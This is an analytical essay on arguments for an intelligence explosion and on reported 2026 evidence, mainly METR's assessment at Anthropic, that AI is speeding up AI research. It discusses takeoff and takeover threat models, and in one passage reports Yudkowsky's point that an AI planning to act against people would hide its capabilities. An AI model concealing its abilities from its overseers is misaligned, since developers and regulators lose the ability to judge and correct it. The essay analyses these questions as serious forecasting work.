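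His evidence for the thesis was thin. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average human designs nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad seems clearly right about the example, though the thesis could still be true for other reasons.

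Chalmers distinguished speed from intelligence. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If each successor does the same, any number of generations fits into four years, as with Yudkowsky's chip designers who run on their own chips. But either speed or intelligence could also increase without the other. The distinction gave Chalmers a partial answer to diminishing returns, since a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of a large gain in intelligence.

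### A conservative argument?

In June 2022 Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, defended the old emphasis on recursion. Nate Soares outlined the post and speaks in it as "I", and his colleague at MIRI Rob Bensinger expanded it. Their argument is short:

1. Human ability is nowhere near the ceiling. (None)
2. A sufficiently smart AI can do the work of improving AI. (Recursion)
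3. The improvements don't run out close to the human level. (Cycles)
4. So a sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve until it leaves people far behind.

They call this "super conservative". By their account, MIRI was arguing around 2008 with people who thought AI was impossible, or that it could never exceed humans by much, and recursion was one clear reason to think it could. They do not conclude that self-improvement has to come first, because if the first general AI is complicated and messy, it might work out dangerous nanotechnology before it understands its own design.

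A reader who reviewed the post objected that this misdescribes the history. Around 2006 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was planning to build a "seed AI", a small program that would improve itself. As late as 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". So recursion was part of the institute's plans as well as its arguments. Soares and Bensinger do acknowledge that seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning took off, and whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on what the institute meant to build.

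### The argument from automated research

The version that most people discuss now starts with AI systems doing the jobs of AI researchers:

1. AI systems will be able to do nearly all the work of AI research. (None)
2. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. (Recursion)
3. The extra research more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, which on fixed hardware means that r is above 1. (Cycles)
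4. Experiments, training runs and the supply of chips don't slow the research too much. (None)
5. So AI progress speeds up, and other technology follows.

If a company can run a million AI systems that are competent researchers, those systems can make ordinary improvements using ordinary research methods. The argument therefore doesn't require a deep insight or an unimaginable shortcut.

The conclusion is also milder than Yudkowsky's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI driving a century of technological progress in a few years. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats rapidly accelerating growth as plausible, partly because economic models in which ideas drive growth allow a feedback loop once AI automates research. It cites a 2023 review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu assessed 12 arguments for and against growth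 speeding up roughly tenfold. They gave even odds that AI would cause this by the end of the century, but stressed their uncertainty.

Neither forecast predicts that one project will take the lead. But the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that faster progress makes a lead of a few months worth more.

### Taking out one mechanism at a time

To test what each mechanism contributes, suppose in turn that it plays no part in AI progress. (A conclusion that loses its support this way might still be true for some other reason.)

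- **Recursion.** People do all the AI research. They can still build machines far better than themselves, as they did for Go. Companies can also spend their revenue on more chips and staff, which is a cycle without recursion, but then growth goes at the pace of people and factories.
- **Cycles.** The AI can improve itself, but each improvement pays for too few others, as with Yudkowsky's compiler. There may be one large burst, and then people have to supply the next idea.
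- **Cascades.** Improvements make the researcher better but don't bring different improvements within reach. Progress can still accelerate if the returns to research are high. A jump would need another cause, such as a great idea or a sudden supply of computing power.
- **Insight.** Progress consists of many small steps. This hardly affects the argument from automated research. Yudkowsky's version fails, because his AI has to understand AI theory before it can redesign itself. A small project also loses the one thing that could set it apart from a richer competitor.
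- **Unforeseeable capabilities.** The AI has only the kinds of method that people already know about. These may be enough for very fast progress, but hours or weeks become hard to defend when the known methods involve long training runs.

| Mechanism removed | Far beyond human ability | Fast | With a jump | In one project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recursion | Survives | Only at the pace of people and factories, apart from bursts | Survives | Weaker |
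| Cycles | Survives | Only in bursts | Survives | Weaker |
| Cascades | Survives | Survives | Weaker | No change |
| Insight | Survives | Survives with automated research, fails in Yudkowsky's version | Weaker | Fails for a small project |
| Unforeseeable capabilities | Survives | Years survive, weeks are doubtful | Survives | Slightly weaker |

The claim that AI will eventually surpass people does not depend on any one of the mechanisms. So a critic who shows that AI cannot improve itself has not shown that people will stay ahead of it, and machines overtaking people at one task after another is not evidence for recursion. Locality, by contrast, requires that rivals fail to copy the leader, even if all five mechanisms operate.

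### What Yudkowsky and Soares said later

Yudkowsky moved away from the view that a takeoff starts with recursion. After seeing how well simple networks did with more computing power, he wrote that he could imagine developers scaling a system past human level without self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had thought necessary. Capability might rise fast well before anything like FOOM began. He added that AI might therefore stay for a while at interesting but not superintelligent levels.

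In September 2021 Yudkowsky explained this further in written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He was confident that a mind well above the level of John von Neumann, with access to its own code, could reach superintelligence, and he thought a somewhat weaker mind might too. He was much less definite about what happens earlier, when developers may get large gains just by training bigger systems for longer. Tallinn suggested calling the start of runaway improvement "the edge" and what follows it "the fall", and Yudkowsky added "a slide" for the earlier gains from scaling. The 2008 argument was about the fall, and Yudkowsky now allowed that scaling might carry AI down much of the slide.

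Soares went further in the discussion under the 2022 post, writing that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for him and that he would expect drastic change even without it. He thought the important threshold was whichever one AI crossed first. It could be the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, the point at which a mind can improve itself, or something nobody has foreseen. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier conflated these thresholds. His median guess was still that some self-modification would play a part. But he thought it would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge opaque network, and that it might not matter until the period of greatest danger was over.

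This makes the position more robust but harder to test. Economists can at least try to estimate a parameter for recursion, but nobody has one for the change that separated humans from chimpanzees, and a threshold that nobody can foresee is equivalent to "magic". Christiano asked Soares whether he expected thresholds solely because of the chimpanzee comparison. Another participant answered that science often has moments when many things suddenly make sense, and that a mind able to do one science can probably do them all, so many fields could open up at once. This argument relies on insight and cascades, and recursion only supplements them.

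### Christiano's continuous picture

Christiano kept recursion and dropped the threshold. His picture, from the same discussion and from his earlier writing, goes like this:

1. Improving AI is one of many jobs that people do.
2. AI will become better than people at this job at about the time it becomes better at other jobs. Christiano's made-up range was that AI would be superhuman at 15–60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research.
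3. For a while, people and AI will share the research.
4. So before any AI is great at self-improvement, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. (Recursion)
5. These systems will make the same kinds of improvement as human researchers, so firms can share them.
6. So progress accelerates over years, in many firms at once, and people can forecast it from the trend. (Cycles)

He expected most of the gains to come from larger networks, better training data and goals, steady improvements in design, and better ways of combining AI systems into teams. A clever new idea might reduce the computing needed for an impressive result twofold or perhaps tenfold, but not a hundredfold. The leaders would therefore be large laboratories that can pay for the computing. He thought it very unlikely that a takeoff would last only weeks or that a small team would cause one.

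This is still very fast by ordinary standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, which is growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, which no large economy has kept up for long. Christiano gave about a one in three chance that the takeoff would be too fast to meet his test.

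Yudkowsky replied that there might be very little sign in economic output beforehand, because regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years and an AI that planned to act against people would have reason to hide how capable it was. Smooth growth can also feel like a jump. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes everything. These are good objections to measuring takeoff by output, but weaker objections to the claim that mediocre self-improvement comes first, because laboratories can see how much their own AI helps with research even when the public can't.

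Christiano also thought that people had misread Hanson. As Christiano recalled it, Hanson speculated in *The Age of Em* (2016) that within a few years of the first brain emulations, stranger AI systems would be able to double their own productivity in a few weeks. So Hanson expected self-improvement eventually, but thought that emulations would change the world first and that the gains would not be local. Soares answered that it matters which comes first, and that events so far count against Hanson's order. Soares is right about the order, since language models have arrived and emulations haven't, but this isn't evidence that gains will be local. Hanson's later description of FOOM, in which a tiny team finds one big innovation in software architecture, shows that he was mainly rejecting the idea of a single decisive insight and an isolated team.

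### Are the growth assumptions too strong?

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence. He doubts that it could then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. To show how much some versions assume, he cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

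- Claims of this size need very strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Resources and physical laws set limits.
- Intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

A period of rapid growth is poor evidence that the growth will continue. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to accelerating population growth, projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and there are now about eight billion people. As people became richer, they chose to have fewer children, which broke the feedback loop between output and population. AI differs in an important way, because a company with more computing power will probably choose to run more AI researchers.

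Thorstad's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find supports the other side. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry's research productivity fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's law by putting in far more labour and capital. But an 18-fold increase in effort is only about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times. A simple estimate, dividing 21 by 4.2, puts r at about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while each doubling of effort still produces several doublings of the result. This doesn't show that AI software has similar returns or that chips will keep improving. Thorstad notes that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end soon, if it hasn't already.

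Thorstad's point about intelligence depends on the scale of measurement. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already admitted that his argument might succeed on one scale and fail on another. The argument from automated research mostly avoids this problem, because its measure of progress is how much computing a given result takes. Thorstad could fairly reply that the argument then implies that AI researchers will take less computing to run, but leaves open how much smarter they will get.

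Bottlenecks are his strongest objection. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. A century of progress at today's pace would then take at least ten years, which is longer than the "few years" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A defender has to argue that AI will also speed up most of the last tenth.

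Training is probably the slow part. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that an AI which redesigns its network has to train the new version, so each round takes at least as long as a training run. It also argues that the AI can't move to a vastly bigger computer if its first training run already needed one of the largest in the world. The post's hardware figures are out of date, but the reasoning holds for any AI that has to retrain from scratch. At three months per run, ten rounds take two and a half years. An AI could shorten this by changing its scaffold, adjusting its existing network, or finding a way to train with much less compute. A takeoff in weeks would require very large gains from one of these, so an argument for it again needs the premise about insight or unforeseeable shortcuts that the newer argument did not use.

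Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, answer critics such as Thorstad partly by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth with evidence about returns to research.

When they presented the paper online, the liveliest dispute was about whether copies of an AI researcher count as additional researchers. A commenter said they don't, because each person a company hires brings new ideas and a different background, while copies have the same blind spots. The presenters replied with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring people has to accept less talented ones, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original, and copies can retrain in different subjects. The commenter agreed that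 a few Avas would help in proportion to their number, but predicted that a company of only Avas would be a "groupthink factory". If that is right, the number of AI researchers will overstate how much research they do, and estimates of r that count each copy as an additional researcher are too high for a company that replaces its whole staff.

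## Which mechanism is at work in AI research now?

AI research in late 2026 looks most like a cycle that still depends on people. AI agents write most of Anthropic's code and help run its experiments, people decide what to try, and the improved models then help with the next round. It is harder to tell whether AI contributes enough to make each round faster than the last. Most of the evidence comes from one company, which redacted the most informative parts.

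### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a total equal to two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models.

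Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which means about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices change the result more:

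- With different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these versions fit the data about equally well.
- When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
- With public models only, the figure is about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

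METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

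News reports tended to drop the words "well-specified tasks". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Benchmarks measure tasks with clear answers, and the ones Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve nearly all of their tasks. METR replies that its judgement rested on more than benchmarks, but readers can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the other evidence.

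### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, though METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster.

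Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed two weaknesses of its own. The first was that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The second was that METR's willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

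In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that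 they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in a threshold. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

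### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

1. Capability grows through better software and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all the extra speed, so it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
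2. Software progress takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour. A gain of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.
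4. After several months of this, the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

Cotra compares each researcher to someone who lives through ten days while one day passes outside. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain through hiring, however many people it hired.

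The result is very sensitive to the first figure and the second step. The table below is based on the assumption that software provided half of ordinary progress, and it leaves out the third step.

| Overall pace | Software must improve | Labour needed if only labour rises | Labour needed if research computing rises equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
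| 2 times | 3 times as fast | 9 times | 3 times |
| 3 times | 5 times as fast | 25 times | 5 times |

So METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 would imply that researchers are about three times as productive. If labour and computing are poor enough substitutes, the calculation no longer works, because no amount of extra labour could triple the pace of software progress without more chips.

Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. They answered by clicking emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement would be more persuasive if the polls had measured the same thing as Cotra's figure, since someone who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast may still wait a week for the result.

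### Code is a poor measure of research

Anthropic's figures on code are more dramatic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic's October securities filing reported that Claude's share was above 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

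These figures mostly show that code output is a poor measure of progress. If the two measures are comparable, output per engineer rose more than fivefold within a few months, but nothing in METR's estimate suggests that research sped up by a similar amount.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the earlier, eightfold increase implied. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code, and every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI reduced coding time to zero, they could produce only twice as much research and code. An eightfold increase means either that they can substitute extra code for other work, or that much of the code has little value. In one version of the July note's model that allows for less important code, researchers are still 2.33 to 2.66 times as productive (METR, 2026). Kwa said that this was his own view and that others at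 METR disagreed.

He also listed reasons why the volume of code might overstate its value. AI may write twice as many lines to do the same job. It may be more than 20 times as fast at low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also write code because they enjoy working with agents. As an invented example, if five of every eight new units of code are worth a tenth of an old one, an eightfold increase in volume is a 3.5-fold increase in value.

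The same problem affects surveys. In May, METR (2026) described a survey with separate questions about speed and value. Speed can overstate the benefit of AI, because people may spend the time they save on tasks that AI does well but that weren't worth doing before. It can also understate the benefit if AI makes more valuable work possible. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from an earlier model, Redwood Research asked for basic facts in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, such as the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it.

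Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated this trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data can't support much confidence in either date.

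Research judgement has improved more slowly than coding. Anthropic showed its models past sessions, each cut off just before a researcher took a wrong turn, and asked for the next step. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Mythos Preview picked a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, against 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. The test favours the models, because the researcher went wrong in every session. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most. This fits the models' weak results when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

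### What other laboratories report

OpenAI has also published figures, so the case does not depend entirely on Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long its coding agents run with how long people work. Until June, the agents in its research organization ran for less time in total than the people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

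According to the same post, people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company noted that its available computing power had also grown considerably. It did not publish an overall speed-up alongside that figure, and agent hours are no better than lines of code as a substitute for that measurement. In November OpenAI published more measures, including its own version of the Epoch index, and described its agents' performance as uneven.

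Google's public figures are less informative about research. In 2026, Alphabet put the share of Google's new code generated by AI at 50%. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time is well measured but small.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that, in public models, the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Benchmarks alone are therefore less likely to settle which mechanism is at work.

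### Four explanations

In the first explanation, AI takes over more of the labour in a cycle that people direct. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This explanation fits nearly all the evidence, including the interventions at OpenAI and METR's finding that AI does not yet contribute much by itself to the core of model training. It is also close to Christiano's view that people and machines will share the work for some years.

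The second explanation is full recursion, in which the AI itself finds and makes the important improvements to its successor. This is already happening in part, since Claude helps build later versions of Claude, but people still choose what to change.

Tom Davidson, who built one of the economic models of AI takeoff, divides the loop into three links in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026): from better AI to more research labour, from more labour to more total research effort, and from more effort to better AI. METR's findings made him think the first link was much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the second, because a doubling without an obvious bottleneck rules out only the most pessimistic views about computing, and shortages could still appear later. He concluded that full automation of AI research would come sooner than he had thought, but he moved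 only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

The third explanation is a one-off change that has little to do with help from AI. In its simplest version, the change is a jump caused by Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. A passage that andsoitis posted on a discussion forum, apparently from Anthropic's account of the model, attributes the gain to human research advances made without meaningful help from earlier models. The scores of later internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend, though one can still argue this from public models alone.

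A mixture is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, which fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. On this reading, the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. The error bars are wide enough that noise could produce much of this pattern.

After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist used the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) to propose a different one-off change. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed once, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore just be the result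 of large-scale reasoning training that began a year later than OpenAI's.

This seems the best objection to METR's 80%. METR can partly accommodate it, since it already attributes much of the initial acceleration to other causes and credits AI mainly with sustaining it. By October 2026 the first gains from a new training method might have faded, and gains from AI's help might have replaced them. But METR's reasons for thinking so are redacted, and a new method that kept yielding gains would produce the same line on the graph.

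The fourth explanation is more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing to match. He uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

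labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour provides 55% of the gain. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI about 44% of the gain. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. OpenAI quickly found other uses for spare chips when it restricted work on its strongest model in August. The computing assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, and other models used about 85% of the freed computing.

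Extra chips would also weaken two other arguments. Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that only labour sped up, and Davidson's inference about bottlenecks assumes that the doubling came from labour. One of the most useful numbers Anthropic could publish is therefore how fast its research computing grew.

### What the next year could show

The explanations make different predictions if Anthropic's hiring and chip purchases continue at their present pace.

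| Explanation | Pace over the next year | Observation that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cycle with people in it | About double the old rate, or rising slowly | More work goes to agents, but projects wait for people's decisions |
| Recursion proper | Rises with each new model | AI finds and tests important changes to training with little human help |
| A jump from Mythos Preview | Falls back towards the old rate | Later models lie on a line parallel to the one before Mythos |
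| A late start on reasoning training | Stays at about double | Other laboratories speed up once, when they adopt the method |
| More research computing | Follows the supply of chips for experiments | Laboratories with the same agents but fewer new chips speed up less |

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but cost could become one. Spending by the heaviest users doubled in about five weeks, according to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's graph. Even if the AI costs OpenAI a tenth of the list price, the company can afford only a few more doublings.

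Past forecasts give reason to be cautious about the slower predictions. Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies AI takeoff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. At the other extreme, Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the second row of the table to be right, and so far the evidence supports the first row better.

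Benchmark scores have such wide error bars that it may take more than a year to distinguish a steady doubling from a slow rise. New models also take time to affect research, because people have to learn to use them and the next training run has to finish. A laboratory could get an answer sooner by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a few months while giving every team the same number of chips. If the teams without it made nearly as much progress, AI's help could not explain much of the acceleration.
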